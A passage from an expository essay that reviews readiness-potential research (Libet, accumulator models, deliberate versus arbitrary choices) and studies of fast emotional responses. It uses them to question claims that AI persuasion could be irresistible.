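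They also devised a more direct test, called *Libetus interruptus*. Participants repeated the task, but on some trials they had to press the button as soon as they heard a click. The clicks were unpredictable, so nobody could prepare for any particular one. If activity is always fluctuating, some clicks should come when it is already close to the threshold, and participants should press quickly after those clicks.

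In the 13 people whose data the researchers could use, the voltage during the half second *before* the click was more negative, as it is in a readiness potential, for the fastest third of each person's responses than for the slowest third. Participants said "coincidence" if a click came just as they were about to move, and the researchers discarded those trials, about 4% of the total. If readiness had simply grown with waiting, fast responses would have come later in the trial than slow ones, but they did not. Something like a readiness potential can therefore precede a movement that a sound triggered. Schurger and colleagues concluded that the potential could reflect spontaneous activity, but said that their study "does not prove" that it does.

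The 2012 model used white noise, in which each random value is independent of the one before. Real brain activity is closer to pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are larger than fast ones and neighbouring values resemble each other. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, put pink noise into the model and asked whether scalp electrodes might record the noise going into the accumulator rather than the total coming out. If the electrodes record the total, the early part of the potential should be larger on trials with a long wait, because the total climbs gently and is already fairly high two seconds before the end. If they record the input, the early part should be smaller on those trials, because weak input makes the wait long. Schurger reanalysed the 2012 recordings and found that the early part was smaller on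 trials with a long wait.

The revised model also had a lower, "warning" threshold, which activity crosses shortly before it reaches the main one. Schurger assumed that the interval between the two crossings helps people judge when they felt the urge. When activity climbs slowly, both the wait and the interval are longer, so people should report earlier urges after longer waits. Thirteen of the 14 participants showed this pattern, but the effect was small. Each extra second of waiting moved the reported urge about 12 milliseconds earlier, and waiting time accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in the reports.

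Both predictions are quite specific, and their success counts in the model's favour. However, the data came from the same 14 people on whom the earlier model had been built. Gavenas and colleagues looked for the difference between long and short waits in a new group of 20 and did not find it.

### Activity that becomes steadier before a movement

If random fluctuations alone explained the readiness potential, brain activity should become more similar across trials only as much as the approach to a threshold requires. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, using a task that gave people a reason to act. Participants watched a cloud of randomly moving dots and waited for it to drift left or right. A correct answer about the direction earned two pence, but the wait could last up to a minute and the session ended after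 an hour. At any time they could press both keys to skip the trial and take one penny. In comparison blocks they could skip only when a cross on the screen turned red, which the researchers timed to match each person's own earlier skips.

In the 22 people analysed, the EEG varied less and less from trial to trial as a self-initiated skip approached, and the drop was larger than before a cued skip. The difference began about 1.5 seconds before the press. Part of the drop is an artefact, because the researchers set every recording to zero at the moment of the press, which removes any variation at that point. But they did this in both conditions, so it doesn't explain why the drop was larger for self-initiated skips. Within single trials, activity also became steadier before self-initiated skips, but slightly more variable before cued ones.

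The accumulator could reproduce this result only after the researchers let the size of the noise vary during the approach to the threshold. In the best fit, the noise shrank before self-initiated skips and grew slightly before cued ones. Khalighinejad and colleagues concluded that a consistent process of noise reduction in the brain precedes self-initiated action.

This supports part of the classical view, since something systematic seems to happen more than a second beforehand. But participants took about 0.7 seconds to react to the red cross, so the earlier part of the comparison is between people who will soon skip and people who are still waiting for a signal. Steadier activity in the first group may mean that they have decided to skip, or that they are considering it. The experiment did not record how often activity became steadier without a skip following.

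### How much of the work the noise does

The most thorough criticism of the model comes from Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*. Haynes also co-wrote the 2008 scanner study that predicted left and right button presses. Bogler and colleagues mainly object that the evidence for the accumulator model is indirect. Nobody has measured the fluctuations that supposedly trigger a movement on a particular trial. Researchers infer them because the model's output, averaged over many simulated trials, resembles an average over many real ones. Bogler and colleagues accept that the model may turn out to be correct, and they do not try to restore Libet's interpretation.

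Bogler and colleagues also argue that descriptions of the model exaggerate the role of noise. In 10,000 simulated trials with the 2012 settings, the constant input had contributed 0.7 on average by the time *x* reached the threshold, while the noise had contributed nothing on average and was often negative. (The threshold is lower than 0.7 because the leak had removed the rest.) They compare the constant input to a strong person pushing at a stuck door, and the noise to a weak person whose slight rattle finally opens it. Both people are necessary, but the strong one supplies most of the force.

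The disagreement is partly about timescale. In one millisecond, the constant input in the equation adds 0.00011, while a typical random step is about 0.003, nearly 30 times larger. But the constant input always pushes upwards, so its total grows in proportion to time. Random steps partly cancel, so their typical total grows only with the square root of time. The two totals are equal after about 0.8 seconds, and after five seconds the constant input has added 0.55, compared with a typical noise total of 0.22. Schurger and colleagues are therefore right that noise determines the exact moment of movement, and Bogler and colleagues are also right that the constant input supplies most of the upward push.

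Bogler and colleagues found that 52.7% of simulated trials ended within the first five seconds, while the average level of activity was still rising. It is therefore less accurate to say, as Schurger and colleagues did, that the constant input first brings activity close to the threshold and the brain then waits for a random crossing. In the 2018 version of the model, with *I* = 0.1, *k* = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256, the constant input alone would raise activity to a resting level (*I*/*k*) of 0.167, which is above the threshold. The noise only changes when activity crosses it.

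Bogler and colleagues then show that a model with no fluctuations during the trial, the linear ballistic accumulator, can fit much of the same data. Each trial begins with a random starting level and a random rate of climb, and activity then rises in a straight line. If the threshold is 6,000, a trial that starts at 2,000 and climbs by one unit per millisecond will end in a press four seconds later. This model produces realistic waiting times and a ramp before the movement. It also explains the interrupted task, since a click that comes when activity is already high will get a fast response whether the activity rose randomly or in a straight line. Gavenas and colleagues point out a weakness in the model. Straight climbs average to a straight line, so they had to delay the start of the climb by 2.5 seconds to get a curve like the real readiness potential.

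In the random-fluctuation model, the timing of the movement stays open until just before it happens. In the straight-climb model, it follows from conditions at the start of the trial, seconds before the participant reports any urge. The models are hard to tell apart, and both sides cite the same experiment on rats. The rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Some neurons fired at rates related to how long the rat would wait, and others ramped up just before it gave up. Schurger interprets these two kinds of activity as the input and output of an accumulator. Bogler and colleagues reply that most of the activity that predicted the waiting time came near the start of the trial or before it, which fits timing that is set early better than a gradual build-up of noise.

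A student in Libet's experiment who felt no urge to move would probably have felt pressure to do so anyway. People in that position may count seconds, hold back an early impulse or wonder whether they are being spontaneous enough. Some of the brain activity recorded before they move may come from these deliberate efforts to follow a strange instruction.

### Asking people whether they were preparing

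If the early readiness potential marks the start of preparation, people might be able to notice that preparation when asked. Gavenas and colleagues tested this with 24 students, 20 of whom showed a readiness potential. The students waited about three seconds and then pressed the space bar whenever they felt like it. On roughly four trials in ten, a tone sounded before they pressed it. They then had to hold still and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard the tone.

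The students said they had been preparing on 27% of these interrupted trials, said they had not on 40%, and were unsure on 9%. On the remaining 24% they pressed the bar anyway, apparently because the movement was too far along to stop.

The voltage in the quarter second before the tone was no different when students said yes than when they said no. The Bayes factor was 0.091, meaning the results were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A build-up did appear before the tone on trials in which students failed to stop. When the researchers mixed those trials with the "yes" trials, the build-up seemed to be linked to awareness of preparing. They think some earlier studies found this link because those studies could not separate people who noticed an intention from people who were already moving.

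Gavenas and colleagues then simulated the experiment with the classical account, the fluctuating accumulator and the ballistic one. Only the fluctuating accumulator reproduced the result, and only if people answered according to whether their activity was rising or falling just *after* the tone. Since random fluctuations can turn at any moment, their direction after the tone reveals little about their level before it. This only slightly favours Schurger's account, because all the models fit equally well if people base their answers on some other signal in the brain. One likely signal is a rhythm of 12 to 20 cycles per second over the motor cortex. It was weaker before the tone when students said they had been preparing, although the Bayes factor for that difference was inconclusive. The fluctuating accumulator also implied that the EEG should differ after the tone between "yes" and "no" trials.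 The recordings showed no such difference, perhaps because the brain's response to the sound masked it.

Libet's defenders can also reply that the simulation of the classical account assumed people can report preparing as soon as the unconscious decision has occurred. Libet's central claim was that they cannot. On his view, if the tone interrupts a student one second before a movement, the student might sincerely deny preparing to move. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the early potential is not a conscious intention, but weaker evidence that it is not an unconscious one.

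### The sound a button is about to make

Another kind of evidence suggests that the potential carries information about what the movement will cause. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) asked people to press a button at their own pace, at least three seconds apart. In some blocks the button always made the same sound, such as a dog's bark. In others it made a sound drawn at random from a set of 48, or no sound. In the blocks with sounds, one press in five was silent, so the researchers could check from the brain's reaction whether people had expected a sound.

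Among the 36 people analysed, the readiness potential was larger when they knew exactly which sound was coming. The difference between the predictable-sound and random-sound conditions first appeared about 1.35 seconds before the press. Random sounds made no detectable difference compared with silence, so expecting a sound without knowing which one was not enough to enlarge the potential. The sounds were irrelevant to the task, and people pressed at the same pace in all three conditions.

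Gärtner and colleagues present this as a challenge to the idea that the potential is accumulated noise. It is a real problem for the view that the early potential has no content, because noise unrelated to the action should not depend on which sound a button makes. It is less of a problem for a mixed account, in which systematic preparation and random fluctuation both contribute to the signal. The equation allows this because its constant input could differ between conditions, but nobody has yet fitted the model to these data.

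The pace of the task also matters. People pressed about every 3.3 seconds, barely more than the minimum, so they probably spent much of each interval preparing for the next press. Schurger and colleagues had warned that tasks with prescribed intervals mix starting a movement with estimating time, and that when waits are as short as the potential itself, ordinary preparation can explain the build-up. In their own study, participants typically waited between 5 and 20 seconds. Someone who presses a button every three seconds can expect a bark well before the exact moment of the next press is settled.

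### What would show that a choice is already fixed

In each of the rival accounts, as researchers have modelled them, activity rises to a threshold and the movement follows shortly afterwards. The accounts differ over what makes the activity rise and when the timing of the movement is settled.

| Account | Source of the slow rise | When the timing is settled |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | Preparation that follows an unconscious decision | When the rise begins, a second or more before the movement |
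| Fluctuating accumulator | Noise and a constant input, averaged backwards from movements | At the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the press |
| Ballistic accumulator | A steady climb at a rate set in advance | At the start of the trial, if nothing intervenes |

All three also concern people who have already agreed to move. *The performance of mind* makes this point about Libet's students, who had consciously decided to flex a finger before any readiness potential began. Only their awareness of the exact timing lagged. In the accumulator, the constant input represents the pressure to do what the task requires, and Bogler and colleagues estimate that it is the largest contributor to the movement. Much of what drives the finger may therefore be a request that the participant understood and accepted.

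To establish the first premise even in Libet's task, researchers would need to find a signal on individual trials before the person is aware of an intention, and then show from continuous recordings that a movement nearly always follows it. The movement would also have to follow when the person learned something new in the meantime. Existing experiments suggest otherwise. A click in the middle of a trial made people press sooner than they would have, and after a tone, students who said they had been preparing to press held still. Even if a ballistic climb had set the time of their movement seconds in advance, that time applied only if nothing else happened.

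The fluctuations may themselves have causes, in which case the outcome was fixed before awareness. Bogler and colleagues note that the models don't establish whether the noise is truly random or only unpredictable to the researcher. But if earlier causes fix everything, they also fix the effects of a warning or a second thought, and many people in such a world still change their minds after hearing a good reason. The argument about AI depends on the brain having completed a choice that later thought cannot change, and so far nobody has shown that the readiness potential is a sign of such a choice.

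## Whether the findings extend to choices that matter

Libet's students had no reason to flex a finger at one moment rather than another, and nothing depended on when they did it. The second premise is that choices people care about form in the same way. In *Free will without consciousness?* (2022), Mudrik, Gur Arie and colleagues distinguish arbitrary decisions, which people don't base on reasons, from deliberate ones, which they do. Taking one of two identical tins from a shelf is arbitrary, and deciding whether to give up meat is deliberate. If the readiness potential is a general sign that the brain has unconsciously decided something, it should come before both kinds of decision.

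### A thousand dollars for a charity

*Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared the two kinds of choice in the same people. The 20 participants were active in their community, for example as volunteers or donors, so they probably cared where money went. Each participant rated 50 non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each one with $1,000. Thirty of the organisations came from opposite sides of disputed causes, such as gun rights and abortion.

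Participants then wore an EEG cap and viewed pairs of causes on a screen, pressing a left or right key as soon as they had decided. In deliberate blocks, they chose which organisation should receive $1,000. In arbitrary blocks, both organisations would receive $500 whichever key they pressed. The researchers signed a commitment to pay for choices selected by lottery. Occasional memory questions gave participants a reason to read the causes even when their choice made no difference.

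Participants took 2.33 seconds on average over a deliberate choice and 0.99 seconds over an arbitrary one. In deliberate blocks they chose the organisation they had rated higher 91% of the time, compared with 52% in arbitrary blocks, which is close to chance. Deliberate choices also took longer when the two ratings were only a point apart, but arbitrary ones did not. Participants therefore seem to have weighed the causes when choosing deliberately and largely ignored them when choosing arbitrarily.

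Maoz and colleagues analysed recordings from 18 participants. In the half second before the key press, they found a clear readiness potential for arbitrary choices, but the voltage for deliberate choices did not differ reliably from zero.

### Absent, or only smaller?

Failing to detect a signal doesn't show that there is none. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 is substantial evidence that a signal exists, one below 0.33 is substantial evidence that it doesn't, and anything in between is inconclusive. For arbitrary choices, the factor was above 300. For deliberate choices, it was 0.47 when the choice was hard and 0.97 when it was easy, so this first analysis was inconclusive for deliberate choices.

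Maoz and colleagues suspected that a slow drift in voltage had built up during the longer deliberate trials and blurred the result. EEG voltage has no natural zero, so researchers pick a stretch of the recording to serve as one. They had used a stretch before the causes appeared. When they instead used the period from 1 second to half a second before the key press, the Bayes factor for deliberate choices fell to 0.332, right at the border. In comments the journal published with the article, a reviewer objected that a readiness potential might already be under way in that period, in which case the new zero would subtract part of the signal they were looking for.

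The slope of the voltage doesn't depend on which voltage is set as zero. Over the last second before the press, the average slope was about seven times steeper for arbitrary choices than for deliberate ones. The Bayes factors were 0.09 for hard deliberate choices and 0.31 for easy ones, which favours no slope. But five of the 18 people had a significant slope before deliberate choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones.

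Maoz and colleagues also checked whether the difference arose because deliberate choices took longer. They compared each person's faster deliberate choices with their slower arbitrary ones, which took 1.63 and 1.40 seconds on average. The difference in the readiness potential remained. The final stage of preparation, on the side of the brain opposite the moving hand, looked the same in both conditions.

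The reviewers also noted that people in arbitrary blocks knew before the causes appeared that either key would do, so they could start preparing early, while people in deliberate blocks had to read the causes first. The readiness potential could therefore differ somewhat even if both kinds of choice used the same mechanism.

Maoz and colleagues find it most plausible that the potential is absent before deliberate choices, but they also argue from the weaker claim that it is much smaller. The weaker claim is safer because they planned the study to detect a signal of about 2.6 microvolts and could have missed a small one. It is also enough to weaken the second premise. People saw the same kind of screen and made the same movements in both conditions, so a signal that shrinks when they have reasons for their choice is a poor general marker of decisions.

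### Later experiments disagree

No published study appears to have repeated the donation task exactly by late 2026. Several others have compared choices with and without something at stake, and their results conflict. In *Free Wally* (2019), Verbaarschot, Farquhar and Haselager had one group play a computer game in which they tried to free an animated whale, and another play a version without that goal. Both groups had clear readiness potentials, which did not differ significantly. Nann and colleagues also found no significant difference between readiness potentials before a 192-metre bungee jump and a one-metre jump, though only two people took part.

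Blignaut and Van den Heever (2022), in *Prevalence of a Late Readiness Potential During a Deliberate Decision-Making Task*, showed participants pairs of crimes and asked them whom to convict or acquit. In deliberate blocks, participants believed that the cases were unsolved and that their answers would help the researchers select a mock jury. In arbitrary blocks, they believed that the cases were solved and that nobody would evaluate their answers. In the 24 people analysed, a readiness potential began about 300 milliseconds before the key press in both conditions. But the researchers had filtered out slow changes in voltage, which probably affected the earlier part of the potential, the main subject of the dispute over Libet. Their result is consistent with the finding that the last stage of preparation is the same for both kinds of choice.

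The most direct challenge comes from *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (2025), by Pech, Caspar and colleagues, including Maoz. Fifty participants squeezed a grip in their left or right hand to choose between two options that would fill virtual buckets with paint. Full buckets earned them money in the rewarded conditions but nothing in the arbitrary condition. This time the readiness potential was larger before the choices that mattered. The evidence was modest, with Bayes factors between about 2 and 4, and making the rewarded choice harder had little or no effect on the potential.

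Pech and colleagues suggest that differences between the tasks may explain the conflict. Their participants were earning money for themselves instead of directing it to a charity. They also had to wait at least a second before responding, whereas the donors pressed as soon as they had decided. Participants may have worked out which option paid more and then prepared the movement while they waited to respond. They also squeezed harder when money was at stake, and earlier research had linked greater effort to a larger readiness potential.

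The donation experiment can't establish that deliberate choices never have a readiness potential, because some choices with real rewards do have one. But the later results give little support to the second premise either, because in all of these experiments the potential shows at most that a movement is coming. None of them used it to predict which charity, criminal or bucket the person would choose.

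### From a finger to a ballot paper

Suppose researchers did find a full-sized readiness potential before every important choice. To conclude that the brain had settled the choice unconsciously, one would still need three assumptions:

1. The early activity is a decision, and not merely an urge or a step towards a decision.
2. The person had not already made a conscious decision that explains the movement.
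3. Whatever settles when a person moves also settles what they do and why.

The philosopher Alfred Mele, who wrote a chapter on decision times for a book edited by Feltz, Missal and Sims, disputes the assumption that the early brain activity is a decision. He distinguishes three states that are easily confused. An urge is a pull towards doing something, which a person can feel without having settled on doing it. A proximal intention is an intention to do something now. A decision is the act of forming an intention when the person has been unsure what to do. People form many intentions without deciding, as when someone unlocks their front door out of habit. Brain activity half a second before a finger moves might therefore accompany an urge, or belong to a process that often leads to a proximal intention but has not yet produced one.

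Mele supports this with reaction times. When people press a button in response to a signal, they form the intention to press *now* after the signal arrives, and the finger moves roughly a quarter of a second later. If an intention to move now works that quickly, one formed 550 milliseconds before the movement should have moved the finger sooner. Libet's defenders can answer that someone waiting for a signal has already prepared the movement, so the comparison may be unfair. But they still need to explain why an unconscious decision to act immediately would take twice as long to take effect.

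The second assumption leaves out the students' earlier, conscious agreement to move. A guest at a party might decide at nine o'clock to leave before midnight, then get up to go at 10.42. Unconscious processes may well explain why the guest got up at 10.42 and not 10.45, but the guest would not have got up at all without the earlier decision. That decision may also have begun unconsciously, but Libet's recordings are no evidence for this, since they cover only the seconds before each movement.

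The third assumption is the hardest to defend. A voter may spend months comparing parties and then a few seconds marking a ballot paper. A buyer may read reviews for an hour before pressing the order button, and a suspect may confess after a night of worrying about an innocent friend. Even if brain activity predicts when each of them acts, it doesn't necessarily explain why they made that choice.

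### How reasons build up to a choice

Researchers often model a choice between valued options as a race. Each option has a running total that rises faster the more the person values it, and the person chooses whichever option reaches a threshold first. Maoz and colleagues built such a model by extending the accumulator model of the readiness potential. In their model, deliberate choices depend on a race in an unspecified brain region that assesses value, "Region X", while arbitrary choices depend on a race in the supplementary motor area, where noise has a much larger effect.

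They chose the numbers so that simulated choices matched the speed of real ones and agreed with participants' ratings about as often. The last column of the table shows how often choices in the real experiment agreed with the ratings.

| Choice | Input for the higher-rated charity | Input for the lower-rated charity | Size of the noise | How often people chose the higher-rated charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
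| Deliberate, easy | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 99% |
| Deliberate, hard | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 83% |
| Arbitrary, easy | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 54% |
| Arbitrary, hard | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 49% |

The threshold is 0.3 in every case, and each total leaks at a rate of just over 0.5. In an easy deliberate choice, the preferred charity's total would reach the threshold without noise after about 2.2 seconds, close to the 2.13 seconds people took. The other charity's total would level off at about 0.12, too low for noise to push it over the threshold often. In an arbitrary choice, both totals would reach the threshold without noise, and the noise is much larger, so chance largely determines which gets there first.

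The simulated supplementary motor area produced a readiness potential before arbitrary choices and only a slight slope before deliberate ones. This matches the recordings, but the researchers had built much of the result into the model by assuming that activity in this area has no threshold during deliberate choices and therefore cannot trigger the movement. They don't claim that only their model would fit, and they did not record a decision forming in "Region X", which is a placeholder.

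In a race of this kind, a new reason can change a choice that is already forming. Suppose that one second into an easy choice, a participant remembers that the preferred charity wasted last year's donations, and the two inputs swap. By then the favourite's total has reached about 0.18, against 0.05 for its rival. After the swap, the favourite's total falls while the rival's rises and crosses the threshold about two seconds later. Someone who read the totals at one second would have predicted the wrong charity. Maoz and colleagues kept the inputs constant and did not test such a case, but their equation implies that an early lead doesn't fix the outcome.

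In the model, a false claim that arrives before a total reaches the threshold can change the totals just as a true one can, so people could still be persuaded by a liar. The model also treats a choice as final when a total first crosses the threshold, although one reviewer observed that participants in the longer deliberate trials might have changed their minds before pressing a key. Finally, it describes choices that take two or three seconds, whereas people choose a pension over weeks, during which they may talk to friends, forget much of what they read and start again. Applying the model to such a choice is an analogy, though the longer period leaves people plenty of time to encounter new reasons.

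### Unconscious influence without a readiness potential

A defender of the second premise can accept all of this and still argue that the absence of a readiness potential proves very little, because it is only one signal, which researchers usually measure over one part of the brain. Unconscious processes elsewhere could shape a deliberate choice without producing a readiness potential. The scanner studies that predicted left and right button presses seconds ahead relied mainly on other regions, and quick feelings might influence a choice in yet another way.

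This is a good reply, and Maoz and colleagues concede most of it. They say that the readiness potential does not capture every unconscious process, that deliberate choices almost certainly have earlier causes in the brain, and that their study isn't positive evidence that consciousness plays a greater part in deliberate choices. In their model, the totals in Region X could rise without the person being aware of them. The donation experiment removes one reason for extending Libet's conclusion to important choices, but it doesn't show that those choices are conscious from the start.

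Mudrik, who also worked on the donation experiment, and her colleagues reviewed other evidence for unconscious influence. Studies have reported that people are more likely to choose a product from the middle of a display, that they are more likely to become organ donors when that is the default, and that the shape of a candidate's face affects how people judge the candidate. Some of this evidence is shaky. A well-known study found that judges granted parole more often after a meal break, but later researchers noticed that prisoners with lawyers had their cases heard first in each session. Mudrik and her colleagues therefore ask what would follow if the findings were sound.

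Mudrik and colleagues classified roughly 60 papers. In most of them, people were aware of the thing that influenced them but not of its influence, like a diner who orders the second wine on the list without realising that its position affected the choice. Mudrik and colleagues argue that such ignorance matters because it can weaken control and responsiveness to reasons. Control is the ability to make things turn out as one wants. Responsiveness to reasons is the ability to recognise considerations for and against an action and to react to them.

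Both abilities come in degrees. Racial bias that partly shapes a judge's sentence makes the decision worse and less free, but the judge may still respond to reasons, such as evidence about how dangerous the defendant is. Mudrik and colleagues add that learning about an influence can give people more control over it.

They also say that if people kept taking the middle product even though they knew about the bias and had a reason to resist it, that would show that this particular choice was not free. "Irresistible" AI persuasion has to mean something close to this, and Libet's experiment did not test for it.

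## Whether fast feelings settle choices before reasons arrive

The readiness potential concerns movements, but people usually buy a car or vote for a candidate partly because of how they feel. Someone who thinks AI persuasion could be irresistible can therefore give up on Libet's experiment and cite research on how quickly feelings form. Psychologists have reported that people can come to like a shape they don't recognise, and that they judge a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing the face for a tenth of a second. If such feelings settle what people do, they would still consider reasons too late to change their choice.

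Discussions of this research often merge three claims. Suppose a voter opens a leaflet and immediately feels that the candidate looks trustworthy. The feeling *arises early* if it comes before she has read any of the text. It *biases* her choice if it makes her more likely to vote for him. It *fixes* her choice if she will vote for him whatever she later reads, hears or remembers.

Timing a reaction can show that a feeling arises early, and comparing people's choices with and without the feeling can reveal a bias. Neither method shows that the feeling fixes a choice, as irresistible persuasion would require. To show that, people would have to stick with the choice even when they had good reasons to change it and time to consider them.

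### Liking without recognising

In 1980 most psychologists assumed that people must identify a thing's features and weigh them before they can like or dislike it. In *Feeling and Thinking*, the social psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that a feeling needs very little of this analysis. He held that feelings come from a partly independent system and are often a person's first reaction. He pointed out that a rabbit that meets a snake has to run before it is sure that the thing moving nearby is a snake.

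His best-known evidence comes from an experiment with meaningless shapes, reported in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized* (Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, 1980). Each participant saw ten irregular octagons in dim light, each flashed five times for a thousandth of a second. Participants then saw ten pairs of octagons clearly, each with one old shape and one new one, and said which they liked better and which they thought they had seen before. The 24 participants identified the old shape only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but they preferred it 60% of the time.

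Participants had therefore come to like shapes that they could not recognise. The effect was modest. The average participant preferred the old shape in six pairs out of ten, compared with the five expected by chance, and eight of the 24 participants showed no overall preference for the old shapes. They also had little else to base a choice on, because hardly anyone has a reason to prefer one irregular octagon to another.

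The experiment also does not show that liking is faster than thinking. Participants took 2.76 seconds on average to say which shape they liked and 2.97 seconds to say which they had seen, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness* (Murphy and Zajonc, 1993) later found that extremely brief images shifted people's judgments of unfamiliar things only if the images were emotional. That fits the idea that a feeling needs less information than other judgments do, but a feeling could need less information without arriving sooner.

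Zajonc argued that feelings arise early, and also that they are "inescapable" and "tend to be irrevocable". On his view, a host can accept being wrong about how much scotch the guests will drink, but can't be talked into liking scotch better than bourbon. Similarly, people buy the cars they like and find the reasons afterwards. Zajonc also cited research by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, who told people that they had done well or badly at a task and later revealed that the result was invented. People's first impressions persisted after this correction, but the effect largely disappeared when the experimenters also explained how first impressions persist.

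If feelings really were permanent, the argument that AI persuasion could be irresistible would be weaker. Zajonc's evidence for their permanence included the claim that attitudes are "virtually impervious to persuasion by communication", and he observed that no argument for spinach reduces a child's dislike of it. A chatbot would have as much trouble as a parent in changing such feelings. An AI could benefit from their permanence only by reaching people before they had any feeling about the matter. People also may not act on a lasting feeling. A child who dislikes spinach may eat it to get pudding, and a guest who loves scotch may ask for water because he is driving.

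Zajonc described the early feeling as "gross and vague" and allowed that further thought may produce a new one. In a later restatement, he called his 1980 paper "rather speculative" and argued that feeling can "at times" come before thought, although the two ordinarily work together.

### Five minutes before an electric shock

The psychologist Richard Lazarus disputed even the weaker version. In *On the primacy of cognition* (1984), he replied that Zajonc's conception of emotion was very different from his own. He later argued in *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion* (1991) that every emotion depends on an appraisal, an evaluation of what a situation means for one's own well-being. For example, someone who knows that bears are dangerous may feel no fear until they judge that a particular bear is a danger to them.

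Lazarus accepted that appraisal is often automatic and unconscious, and Zajonc agreed that participants must have discriminated between the octagons in some primitive way. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether to call such a minimal process "cognition". We could answer that either way and still not know whether slower thinking can change the feeling afterwards.

In a more useful experiment from Lazarus's own laboratory, Folkins told participants that they would receive an electric shock, after a wait of 30 seconds for some groups and up to several minutes for others. Stress was greatest with the shortest waits and lower in people who waited three or five minutes. Interviews suggested that this was because participants who had a few minutes began to reconsider what was going on, and told themselves that an academic researcher would not dare to injure them.

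The shock experiment measured alarm rather than a choice, and its participants had a good reason to calm down. Still, their alarm arose quickly in response to a threat they took seriously, and a few minutes of ordinary thinking, about the length of a short chatbot conversation, weakened it.

### A shortcut to the amygdala

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux gave the idea of fast feelings an anatomical basis by studying rats that had learned to fear a sound. Signals from the ear reach the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, and usually go on to the cortex for detailed analysis. LeDoux found a second, direct connection from the thalamus to the amygdala, a structure that helps detect danger. He called the direct route the low road and the route through the cortex the high road. In a passage that *Wired to Connect* quotes, he described the low road as a "quick and dirty processing pathway"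 that lets an animal begin to respond to something before fully knowing what it is.

Many researchers assumed that people have a similar shortcut for vision. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, argued that the evidence for it was poor. The cortex is very fast, and some frontal areas in monkeys respond to a picture within 40 to 70 milliseconds. The human amygdala seemed slower, with single neurons first responding at around 200 milliseconds. They also described a patient whose amygdala was completely destroyed on both sides. She picked out fearful faces among others at a normal speed, so at least that kind of rapid detection doesn't require an amygdala. When a difficult task takes up people's attention, the brain's response to emotional pictures shrinks greatly or disappears, which is hard to explain if the response is fully automatic.

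Another problem is that researchers often infer speed from how briefly they show a picture. People can judge whether a face looks threatening after seeing it for 39 milliseconds, but Cauchoix and Crouzet (2013) explain in *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* that this measures only how long the visual system needs to take in the image. The brain can keep processing the image after it disappears. In the fastest tests of responses, people's eyes moved towards a face or an animal after 100 to 120 milliseconds, and they could report seeing an animal after about 250. Cauchoix and Crouzet knew of no evidence that people process emotional pictures faster than other pictures.

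Better recordings have since renewed support for the low road. *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* (2016) reported that electrodes inside the human amygdala picked up responses to fearful faces well before any fear response in the visual cortex. *Rapid processing of threatening faces in the amygdala of nonhuman primates* found an even earlier signal in monkeys. In *Rapid Processing of Invisible Fearful Faces in the Human Amygdala*, Wang, Luo and colleagues detected a quick response when visual noise kept people from consciously seeing the face.

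| Recording from the amygdala | Earliest response |
|---|---|
| Monkeys: threatening compared with other expressions, in the studies that Pessoa and Adolphs reviewed | 120–250 ms |
| Monkeys: threatening faces, in *Rapid processing of threatening faces in the amygdala of nonhuman primates* | Within 50 ms |
| People: single neurons responding to pictures, in the studies that Pessoa and Adolphs reviewed | About 200 ms |
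| People: visible fearful faces, in *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* | 74 ms |
| People: invisible fearful faces, in the study by Wang and colleagues | 88 ms |

McFadyen, Mattingley and Garrido (2019) added anatomical evidence in *An afferent white matter pathway from the pulvinar to the amygdala*, tracing a likely visual shortcut in brain scans of 622 people. It is less clear what the shortcut carries. The 2016 recordings showed an early response to fearful faces but not to happy or neutral ones, whereas *Subcortical amygdala pathways enable rapid face processing* found that the shortcut played the same early role for fearful and happy faces.

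Some feelings, or at least the brain's first reactions to a threat, probably do begin within a tenth of a second, but that doesn't show that they influence what people do. In the study of invisible faces, each face appeared for 33 milliseconds, and the nine patients then had to say whether it was fearful, happy or neutral. They were right less than 30% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Wang and colleagues wanted this result because it showed that the faces were invisible, and they excluded a patient who did better. It also means that the amygdala could respond to a fearful face without helping the person identify the fear.

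*An auditory "low road" for threat processing in humans* (Cinca-Tomás, Kosteletou-Kassotaki et al., 2026) reports a similar gap between an early reaction and what people did. The researchers taught participants to associate one voice with a burst of unpleasant noise, then compared their reactions to that voice and to a harmless one. When the threatening voice fluctuated rapidly in loudness, as a scream does, it produced a stronger brain response within 80 milliseconds. Participants' pupils also differed during the first 180 milliseconds, but this period starts at the onset of the sound, before the sound could have had any effect, so the exact timing is doubtful. When participants pressed a button to show whether each voice came from the left or the right, they were more accurate but slower with the threatening voice. The researchers suggest that the threat made them freeze slightly, as frightened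 animals do.

These studies use alarming faces and sounds because researchers expect evolution to have prepared the brain for them. *A fast pathway for fear in human amygdala* found no rapid response even to photographs of emotionally arousing scenes. In October 2026, Weidner, Götze and colleagues wrote in *Distinct Visual Pathways of Threat Retrieval in Fear‐Conditioned Faces* that it was still unknown whether the fast signals extend to neutral faces that people have learned to associate with a threat. A sales pitch or a political argument is much less like a snarling face than a neutral face is, and the listener has to understand the words before they can cause alarm.

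LeDoux has also changed his account of what the low road does. In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) argues that people have inherited a circuit that detects threats and starts defensive behaviour, but that this is not a fear circuit. On his current view, fear comes from cognitive processes in the cortex. If he is right, the low road can make a walker jump back from a snake, but the fear of snakes that might influence where the walker goes on holiday depends on slower processes that also handle memories and reasons.

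### A face, a tenth of a second and an election

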